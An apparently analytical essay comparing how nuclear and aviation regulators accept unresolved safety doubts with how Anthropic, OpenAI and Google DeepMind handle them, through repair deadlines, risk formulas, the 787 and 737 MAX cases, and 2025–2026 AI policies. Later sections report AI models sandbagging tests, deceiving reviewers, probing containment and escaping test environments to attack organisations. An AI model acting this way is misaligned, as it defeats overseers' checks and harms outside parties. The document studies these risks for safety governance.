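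Copying assessment findings for AI would be especially risky, because they rely on another organisation to finish the work. In Britain, the company that holds the nuclear site licence is legally responsible for safety. It must comply with 36 licence conditions, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, can stop it at the next hold point. A hospital that buys access to an AI model may be the only organisation able to check how its staff use the model, but it normally holds no comparable licence. If the developer leaves the hospital a doubt to resolve and the hospital fails to do so, there may be no regulator to notice. Until the law requires customers to resolve such findings, the developer should remain responsible for them and withhold access from customers who have not done the work.

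GDA also depends on a stable design. The designer has to freeze a description of the reactor on a stated date, and the safety case must match it exactly. If the design changes later, ONR may reassess the parts affected, directly or indirectly. An AI developer could similarly freeze a particular set of weights, instructions, tools and safeguards, but would find it much harder to work out what a later change affects. Engineers can usually trace which systems depend on a new pump, but further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't mean to change, so old test results may no longer apply.

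Even the two-year assessment that British regulators are aiming for would outlast many AI models, which developers often replace within months. Limited permissions like those at Hunterston would fit that pace better. A regulator could limit them by use, for example by allowing a set number of fine-tuning jobs before the developer has to stop and repeat its tests. This would suit a doubt that inspectors can measure, such as how often attack data gets past a filter, but not a doubt about sandbagging, which repeating the tests cannot settle.

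## How aviation authorities accept aircraft with open items

A new reactor holds no fuel while regulators resolve its open items, but a new airliner carries passengers from its first day in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore tries to settle every significant doubt about a design before approving it. After approval it is much more tolerant, routinely letting airliners take off with broken equipment and sometimes with a design flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed yet.

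### When a design does not fit the rules

An applicant for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, has to show that the aircraft meets every regulation that applies to it. Sometimes nobody is sure how a regulation applies, or no regulation covers a new technology. FAA staff then open an issue paper, which records the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and eventually the conclusion. An issue paper works much like a defeater card. It stops people losing track of the doubt, but somebody still has to answer it, normally before the FAA issues the certificate. The answer often takes one of these forms:

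| Tool | What the FAA decides | Effect on the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition | The rules do not cover a novel feature, so the FAA writes a new rule for this design | Resolves it, if the rule addresses the right hazard and the design meets it |
| Finding of equivalent safety | The design does not meet the letter of a rule, but other features make up for it | Resolves it, if the comparison is sound |
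| Exemption | The applicant need not meet a rule, because this serves the public and safety does not suffer | Leaves the shortfall in place, often with conditions or a time limit |
| Operating limitation | The aircraft may fly only in certain conditions | Bounds it by keeping the aircraft away from the hazard |

For example, an authority might accept an emergency exit slightly smaller than the rules require as equivalent if passengers can get out just as fast. It can also certify an aircraft that nobody has shown to be safe in icing, but ban it from flying in ice.

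Exemptions are the most contentious way to accept an open item, because the aircraft flies with a known shortfall. Boeing requested one for the 737 MAX 7, whose engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine's inlet if pilots left it on too long in dry air. Until Boeing had a permanent fix, pilots were to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icing conditions. Critics objected to relying on pilots to remember this, and Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024.

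Special conditions can become routine. In a 2025 notice, the FAA pointed out that it had already published substantially identical conditions several times. The first special condition for a new technology is riskier, because the regulator has to describe a hazard it has little experience with. The FAA faced this problem when it wrote the conditions for the Boeing 787's batteries.

### Flying with known faults

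Everything installed on an aircraft has to work for the aircraft to match its type certificate. Applied literally, this requirement would ground a plane for a failed landing light, even in daylight. A minimum equipment list therefore specifies which items may be out of order and under what conditions. According to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a board of specialists draws up a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser.

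The list leaves out obviously necessary parts such as wings, engines and landing gear, and anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. For each item on it, the list specifies how many the aircraft needs, what mechanics or pilots must do before it flies, and where it may fly. For example, a plane with broken de-icing equipment can fly a route without ice, and one with failed distance-measuring equipment might have to stay below 24,000 feet.

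The airline also has to repair the item in time:

| Repair category | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list specifies for that item, in days, flights or hours |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

The day a fault is discovered doesn't count toward the time allowed for repair. If a pilot reports a category C fault on the morning of 26 January, the airline has until the end of 5 February to repair it.

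The time allowed matters because a deferred fault is present on many flights instead of one. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in a draft revision, gives a way to estimate the effect. Compared with repairing the fault after the flight on which it appears, deferral multiplies the number of affected flights by about

1 + P × (T/2) / t

where P is the chance that the airline defers the repair, T is the longest permitted deferral in flight hours, and t is the length of a typical flight. Suppose an aircraft flies ten hours a day in two-hour trips, and the airline defers 80% of repairs. With a ten-day limit, 21 times as many flights carry the fault. With a three-day limit, the figure is 7.

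Mechanics often don't need to know why an item failed before they defer its repair. If the aircraft stays away from ice, it doesn't matter whether the de-icing system has a bad valve or a bad wire. If an item works only some of the time, the airline may have to treat it as "considered inoperative", which means nobody may use it until it is repaired. This rule makes sense for any doubtful safeguard, because an unreliable one can mislead the people who depend on it.

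### How a failure budget sets the time limit

The standard repair categories set time limits in round numbers, and specialists assign items to them largely by judgment. For electronic engine controls, engineers calculate the permitted time instead. Prescott and Andrews trace this practice, called time-limited dispatch, to the 1980s, when electronic controls replaced hydromechanical ones and pilots could no longer use the older system as a backup. To compensate, the new controls typically have two channels, either of which can run the engine. *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems*, an SAE International standard revised in 2018, describes how to calculate the time an aircraft may keep flying with a fault in the redundant parts.

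The usual budget for airliners is an average of ten losses of thrust control per million flight hours. Suppose a healthy control system loses thrust control 4 times per million hours, and one with a failed channel does so 64 times. If x is the share of flying time with a failed channel, the average stays within budget when

4(1 − x) + 64x ≤ 10

so x can be at most 10%. If a channel fails once in every 10,000 hours, each failure can therefore last 1,000 hours before someone has to repair it. If channels fail twice as often, the limit drops to 500 hours. If a healthy system already uses 8 of the 10 permitted losses, it drops to about 360. Real systems have many kinds of fault, which all have to share the same budget.

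Even if the average failure rate is acceptable, a few flights could be very dangerous, so a second limit applies to the failure rate while a fault is present. *Time-Limited Dispatch*, a summary from the University of Nottingham, puts the boundaries at 75 and 100 failures per million flight hours. The aircraft may fly with the fault for a long interval if the rate is below 75, and for a short one if it is between 75 and 100. Above 100, it may not take off, however rare the fault is.

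The calculation relies on engineers knowing how often each part fails and on the two channels not failing for the same reason. Both channels may run the same program, so a software error could disable them together. Engineers generally leave such errors out of the failure budget and try to prevent them through a demanding development process.

### Directives and the risk of waiting

Equipment lists and dispatch limits deal with faults that engineers expected. If a fault shows that the design itself may be unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or ground every affected aircraft. Because a permanent repair can take months to design, many directives are interim measures that let aircraft keep flying until the repair is ready.

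To decide how urgent a problem is, FAA engineers use the risk assessment method TARAM. Its handbook dates from 2011, and MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reported that the agency had opened the revision for comment. For a fault that occurs at a constant rate, the expected number of deaths is

F × U × N × T × C × I × E

- F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour.
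- U is the hours each aircraft flies per day.
- N is the number of aircraft.
- T is the number of days.
- C is the chance that the fault leads to an accident.
- I is the share of people on board who die in such an accident, with deaths on the ground added.
- E is the number of people on board.

Suppose a fault occurs once per million flight hours, 400 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, one fault in a hundred causes a crash, and each crash kills all 150 people on board. The expected toll is 0.0048 deaths a day, or about 61 over 35 years, the handbook's default life for an airliner. The draft's guideline for a safety issue is 3 expected deaths, so the FAA would normally require a repair.

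The draft also allows up to 3 expected deaths while the repair is under way, a limit this example would reach after 625 days. The limit drops to 1 expected death, reached after about 208 days, if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline. An interim measure that halved the risk would double these times. Separate limits protect people on unusually risky flights. The FAA should consider urgent action if the chance of death per flight hour is above one in a million, and the aircraft should not carry passengers if it is above one in 100,000.

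The FAA describes these as guidelines that managers may depart from, and it wants managers to correct problems as soon as reasonably practical instead of using the whole allowance. In practice, the method weighs an open doubt by expected harm. Engineers must write down a number for every step between the fault and the deaths it could cause, so other people can challenge the weakest one.

The draft tells engineers to use their best estimates rather than deliberately cautious ones, because cautious estimates could divert limited resources from worse problems. That is reasonable for ranking hundreds of minor faults, but less suitable when an input is little more than a guess. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the existing handbook did not explain how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. The draft now recommends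 trying high and low values and singles out human reliability as an input worth testing.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013 a mechanic in Boston found smoke and flames coming from a lithium-ion battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787. Only cleaning and maintenance staff were on board, according to *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents. Nine days later a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the whole fleet was soon grounded, according to NIST, a US government research institute.

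The FAA had set special conditions for the 787's batteries because its regulations didn't adequately cover the technology, as AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) explains. One condition required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. But Boeing and FAA representatives later told the NTSB that they had applied this condition only to failures that produced both smoke and fire, and had thought that only overcharging could cause such a failure. Boeing had predicted less than one smoke event per ten million flight hours, but the fleet had two in under 100,000.

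The special condition covered the right hazard. The main problem was that Boeing and the FAA were wrong about what could cause it, and they checked the design against the causes they had in mind.

In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesign of the 787's battery system and let the aircraft fly again, although investigators still didn't know why the battery cells had failed. Boeing had added insulation between the cells, so that one overheating cell was less likely to make its neighbours overheat, and changed the charging system and production tests. It also put each battery in a sealed steel box with a tube to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

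The steel box made it possible to accept the open question. Boeing had listed dozens of possible causes and taken steps against them, but that alone would have repeated the original mistake if the list was incomplete. The box works the same way whether a cell fails from overcharging, a manufacturing defect or something nobody has thought of. It relies on other assumptions, such as that the box can withstand the heat and pressure of a failing battery and that the aircraft can manage without that battery's power. But engineers can test these on the ground by making cells fail inside the box, and a battery holds a limited amount of energy.

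In its final report, which FlightGlobal covered in December 2014, the NTSB blamed an internal short circuit in one battery cell, which spread heat to the others. It could not establish what had caused the short circuit, though it found that the manufacturer's process allowed defects in the batteries. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014) quoted a critic who thought some people would be more comfortable with "a proper root cause analysis". The critic has a point about the batteries if every credible doubt must be answered, but the claim that mattered for passengers was that a battery failure would not endanger the aircraft.

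That claim was tested in January 2014, when maintenance staff at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke coming from a parked 787. One of the eight cells in its battery had overheated, but the failure had not spread to the others. One incident on the ground is modest evidence, though it was the kind of failure the new design was supposed to survive.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

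On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned of possible "impact with terrain" and pointed crews to existing procedures for such a malfunction, according to a briefing paper by the House Transportation Committee (2019). This reminder was the interim measure while Boeing rewrote the software.

According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, FAA engineers ran a TARAM analysis of the remaining risk on 3 December. They projected that, even with the directive in force, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people, if nobody fixed MCAS. The analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

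The figure of 15 crashes, often quoted as the number the FAA accepted, is for a fleet that is never repaired. The FAA was deciding only about the months until July. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the risk over that period. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months make up roughly 270 aircraft-years, which implies a 3% chance of a crash and about five expected deaths. That is above the draft handbook's limit of one expected death for preventing a second accident. But if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the risk to each passenger would have been about 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour, far below the level for urgent action. A manager who trusted the inputs could therefore have thought a short delay defensible.

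The result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If everything else stays the same, it changes like this:

| Pilots who fail to react properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 75 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 24% |
| 1 in 4 | 375 | 50% |

There were good reasons to doubt the first row. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test, so FAA engineers may not have known of it. But they did know about two Lion Air crews, one of which had crashed. The day before the crash, the other crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft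 and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Two flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but they give little support to 99 successes in 100.

The first crews had not seen the FAA's directive, so it was reasonable to expect its reminder to help later crews, but nobody had measured how much. The malfunction also set off several alarms at once, so pilots first had to work out which problem they were dealing with. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision by saying that "pilots are part of the system". This is true of every airliner, and is a good reason to test how pilots respond as carefully as the software.

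The assumption about time was also optimistic. The risk grew each month because Boeing kept delivering aircraft, nearly 150 of them in the five months after the Lion Air crash. A July deadline left little margin if the problem turned out to be larger than it looked.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated again because of a false sensor reading. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using, as the procedure required, but at that speed they could not move the controls enough by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A yes-or-no estimate of whether pilots react properly cannot easily account for a crew that takes the right step and still crashes.

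The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), work after the second crash identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents, and Boeing submitted new software that used both flight control computers. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, 16 months after it had once expected the fix.

Investigators also found weaknesses in how the FAA made the decision. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Bahrami told the House committee that he did not know the details of the risk analysis. According to HSToday, the inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as groundings, and the FAA agreed.

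### Why the two interim measures differed

The FAA made a better decision after the 787 fires than after the Lion Air crash, even though it knew much less about what had caused the fires. Within weeks of the crash, it knew that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS and that Boeing had to change the design.

The 787's steel box did not depend on a correct explanation of why the cells had failed. The MAX directive, however, assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it in time, as Boeing had when it first judged MCAS safe. The Lion Air crash had put that assumption in doubt. If it was wrong, the original design was unsafe and the interim measure wouldn't work either.

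A decision-maker can check for this by assuming the doubt is correct and asking whether the proposed measure would still help. The 787's battery box would still contain the smoke if the cells could overheat for an unknown reason, but a reminder of the procedure would help only a little if ordinary pilots couldn't cope with MCAS. Disabling MCAS on its own might not have been simple, because Boeing had added it to meet rules on how the aircraft handles, but the FAA could have grounded the fleet until the new software was ready.

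The 787 also stayed on the ground until its interim protection was in place, whereas the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the repair. This may be partly because the 787's two failures came nine days apart, which made it hard to dismiss the first as bad luck. In February 2019, FAA officials were still describing the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

### What AI developers would need to copy this

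A developer could write a minimum equipment list for the parts of the system around an AI model, such as web access, memory, fine-tuning, logging and the filters that screen customers' data. The list could not cover the model's own components, because nobody can identify the one that helps attackers and run the model without it. It could, for example, require fine-tuning to stop at once if the filter on training data fails, but allow the service to continue for three days if a backup copy of the logs fails. The developer would have to set these time limits before launch, when nobody is yet losing money from an outage.

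Calculating the times from a failure budget would be much harder for a language model. Engineers know roughly how often an engine-control channel fails because many identical units have flown for millions of hours. A language model may change every few months, and deliberate misuse has no steady rate. A second copy of the model is also a poor backup, because both copies will tend to make the same mistakes. The failure budget for an engine control also leaves out its software, which is the part that a neural network resembles.

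The same gap affects TARAM. The developer of the cyber model could easily count customers and sessions and could estimate the damage from a successful attack, but it could not give a well-founded figure for the chance that a fine-tuned copy turns a failed attack into a successful one. In the MAX analysis, one weak number of this kind could change the risk estimate more than twentyfold, and an AI developer may have several such numbers.

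Measures that work regardless of the cause are therefore especially valuable for AI. Running the cyber model on a network isolated from the internet would limit remote attacks whether the danger came from fine-tuning, the model deliberately failing tests, or something else. But a developer repeats the error in the MAX directive if it worries that a model will deceive people and responds by asking staff to review the model's work. In Google DeepMind's tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection in more than a third of cases.

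A capable AI model is harder to contain than a battery. Boeing could calculate how much heat eight cells would release, and the cells would not look for weaknesses in their enclosure. An AI agent may look for such weaknesses to finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute saw something like this when agents in its cyber tests took action against real people. A developer that relies on isolation should have testers try to break it with help from the most capable models available, and should repeat the tests before putting a stronger model inside.

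## What AI developers do when doubts remain

Nuclear and aviation regulators judge safety cases that other organisations have written, but a frontier AI developer usually writes its own rule, gathers the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the nonprofit model evaluator METR, lists features that the companies' policies share, including commitments to halt deployment, and sometimes development, if a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are ready. Those commitments apply once a developer knows that a model is dangerous. When the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on the company and on which version of its policy is in force.

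### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed the company's stricter safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 meant filters to block requests for such help and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Since October 2024 it had also required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds.

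Anthropic had been able to make that case for earlier models, but not for Opus 4. In one trial, people planning a simulated attempt to acquire a biological weapon did about 2.5 times as well with the model as with the internet alone. The company thought this result was too close to its threshold to rule out the risk, although it had not shown that the model crossed the threshold. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution and released the model.

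Anthropic therefore used precaution to choose the safeguards, not to decide whether to release. Because the question remained unanswered, Anthropic had to do some security work and wrongly blocked some conversations, but it could still launch the model. This was possible only because the stricter safeguards already existed. Anthropic had not yet built the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, and it said it had ruled out the need for them. If it couldn't have ruled that out, it would have had to hold the model back or change the rule.

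Other developers soon made similar choices. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that it was. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after the model reached an early-warning threshold for help with weapons. According to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*, by December OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk.

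Eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk was many users getting around the filters, not theft. That is plausible, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it invites the same suspicion that critics had about the raised crack limit at Hunterston B.

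### From fixed levels to "a strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The company still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe safeguards it already has, but it no longer lists controls for more capable future models because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, the policy describes the arguments a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

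This resembles a safety case, and British nuclear regulation also relies more on arguments than on lists. But an ONR inspector decides whether a reactor designer's argument is good enough, and nobody has that role at Anthropic. The strong argument is also only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons and for sabotage by its own models, but does not guarantee it. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks.

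Most of Anthropic's firm promises are about procedure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final deployment decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, unless comparisons with rivals were important to it.

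The 2025 policy required a particular set of safeguards when Anthropic could not rule out a danger. Version 3.4 treats that failure as one consideration in a judgment about risks and benefits. This is closer to weighing expected harm, but Anthropic does not have to state a probability or compare release with waiting. A decision-maker with good judgment may do better under the new policy, since a fixed list can require the wrong safeguards, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had broken the policy.

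A Risk Report also differs from a hold point because Anthropic does not have to publish one before each release. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. For some models it uses only internally, it may review the decision months later, in the next report, and state whether it still looks reasonable. Such a review can help Anthropic learn from a mistake but comes too late to prevent it.

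External review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers have about 30 days and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot block anything.

The new policy is clearer than its predecessor in one respect. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk because of rival models. The company can then say openly that it is deploying a model whose safety it has not established, instead of overstating the case for its safety to justify the decision.

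### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers three threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic set out the misalignment argument more formally than the other two. Anthropic grades its claims with words such as "unlikely" and "low". The report's limitations section serves as a list of open defeaters, giving reasons the claims might be wrong.

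These doubts affected the ratings or Anthropic's confidence in them, but did not stop the company from continuing. For example, its models scored too well on the best tests of research ability for those tests to show that an ability was missing. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is. Under Assurance 2.0, any claim that depended on those tests would have become unsupported until somebody found other evidence.

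Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered some conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document. Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating for known weapons, but to no worse than "low".

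One of the safeguards that justified releasing Opus 4 was therefore incomplete from the start. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are probably less likely than the public to be attackers. But the safety argument depended on the filters running, and for eleven months Anthropic did not notice that some of them weren't. It would probably have found the gap within days if it had tracked a simple indicator, such as the share of all conversations that pass through the filters.

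The verbal grades are hard to combine because each covers a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for probabilities of up to 33%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt sabotage, escape detection and cause irreversible damage, and a report rates each step "unlikely". If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8% when each has a 20% chance, and about 9% when each has a 45% chance.

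The steps may not be independent either. A model clever enough to attempt sabotage at the right moment may also be good at hiding it. If the first step has a 20% chance, but each of the other two has a 60% chance once the first has happened, the chance of all three is 7.2%. Anthropic could keep its verbal grades and give a probability range for each, so that readers could see how much the conclusion depends on assuming the steps are independent.

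The overall assessment therefore in effect accepts the doubts on the record. It falls short of Bloomfield and Rushby's version of acceptance, because one grade for a whole threat does not show how much risk each open doubt contributes or which answer would change the grade. The record is still valuable, because without the report outsiders might never have learned about the missing filters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credited Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

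According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Continuing without a pause therefore depends on following those safeguards, and the missing filters show why somebody has to check that they are in place.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause fits the rule of blocking release until someone resolves the doubt, although Anthropic's policy did not clearly require it. Version 3.4 of the policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in situations where it has not promised to.

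Pausing general release while smaller-scale research continues makes sense, because weak filters matter most when anyone can use a model. But the condition for ending the pause is vague. When ONR leaves an issue open, the designer has to submit a plan for resolving it. A comparable plan from Anthropic would state who will test the filters and how often testers may get past them if release is to resume. Without such a standard, outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether Anthropic resumed release because the filters had improved enough or because it no longer wanted to wait.

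### OpenAI's rules for unresolved questions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The company's leaders decide what counts as sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the leaders may approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

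In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the framework when early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did before it knew whether Astra had reached that level. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it applied its strictest security to work involving the model. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

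On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, so OpenAI had been right to act before it was certain. If it had treated Astra as less capable until then, more than three weeks of work on a Critical model would have taken place under weaker controls.

The August measures also set an unusually clear default for alerts. When monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want to continue. Such a rule takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, not counting the work lost to needless pauses.

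A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from alerts to whole training runs. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate.

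卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, that under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, an employee other than the safety case's main authors looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

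The dissent report resembles the countercase in Assurance 2.0, though the training team has to answer it but need not refute it. Letting any one leader veto the run is a stronger protection. Suppose three leaders review a case with a serious flaw, and each has an even chance of finding the flaw convincing. If they judge independently, at least one will veto the run 87.5% of the time, while a majority vote would stop it only 50% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers share the same deadline or defer to the same boss.

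A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This protects against alerts that staff overlook, but acknowledging an alert does not resolve it. OpenAI therefore also needs the August rule, so that an employee cannot keep a run going just by acknowledging the alert.

These guidelines apply earlier than most deployment rules, which makes sense for systems that can do harm during training. OpenAI was still implementing them in September. The guidelines do not specify how much doubt may remain in a safety case.

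OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company, and release to customers. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

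In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flagged a concern, and then allowed 30 minutes to investigate. If staff used all that time before ordering a stop, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total response time. An automatic stop is valuable mainly because it removes the human decision, so OpenAI benefits most from using it for events that are easy to recognise and never acceptable.

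OpenAI tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed while employees were using it, in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A commitment to reopen a safety case should work this way, although OpenAI had no evidence of the problem until the model failed.

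### Whether OpenAI followed such rules under pressure

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report.

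The employees had raised a credible doubt by email, but nobody had to answer it. The dissent report in the September guidelines would partly fix this, because the training team has to respond to it in writing before a run goes ahead. It would have helped in this case only if the person writing it had known about the security problem.

There is also some evidence that doubts can stop a product. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a machine-written comparison of coverage by 15 outlets, says that OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because of researchers' safety concerns. A company gives up more by canceling a finished model than by delaying a feature, but this one case does not show which doubts would be enough to stop the next model.

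### Google DeepMind's approval rule

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to formally requiring a safety case before release. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company develops safeguards and writes a case that these safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reports that the company allows general deployment only if a governance body approves the case. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

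The rule blocks release until the governance body is satisfied, which may be well before anyone has answered every credible doubt. Google DeepMind's framework does not define when a case is adequate or explain how the body should handle open defeaters, so the company has no published standard for when release can go ahead. The outside reviewers of its scheming case wanted answers to doubts that the company had been willing to leave open.

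Google DeepMind requires a safety case only once it decides that a model has reached a critical level. An inconclusive test could therefore matter more before the governance body meets than during its review. The company's early-warning thresholds reduce this problem by prompting a response before a model clearly reaches the critical level.

The table compares the policies when a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold:

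| Policy | What happens to the open question | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | The developer applies stricter safeguards, then may release | Precaution, combined with added safeguards |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | Two senior people judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Weighing harms and benefits, with the doubt on record |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Leaders decide whether safeguards have minimised the risk enough | Approval with safeguards |
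| OpenAI's training guidelines | Any senior reviewer can stop the run | Blocking, if one reviewer finds the doubt credible |
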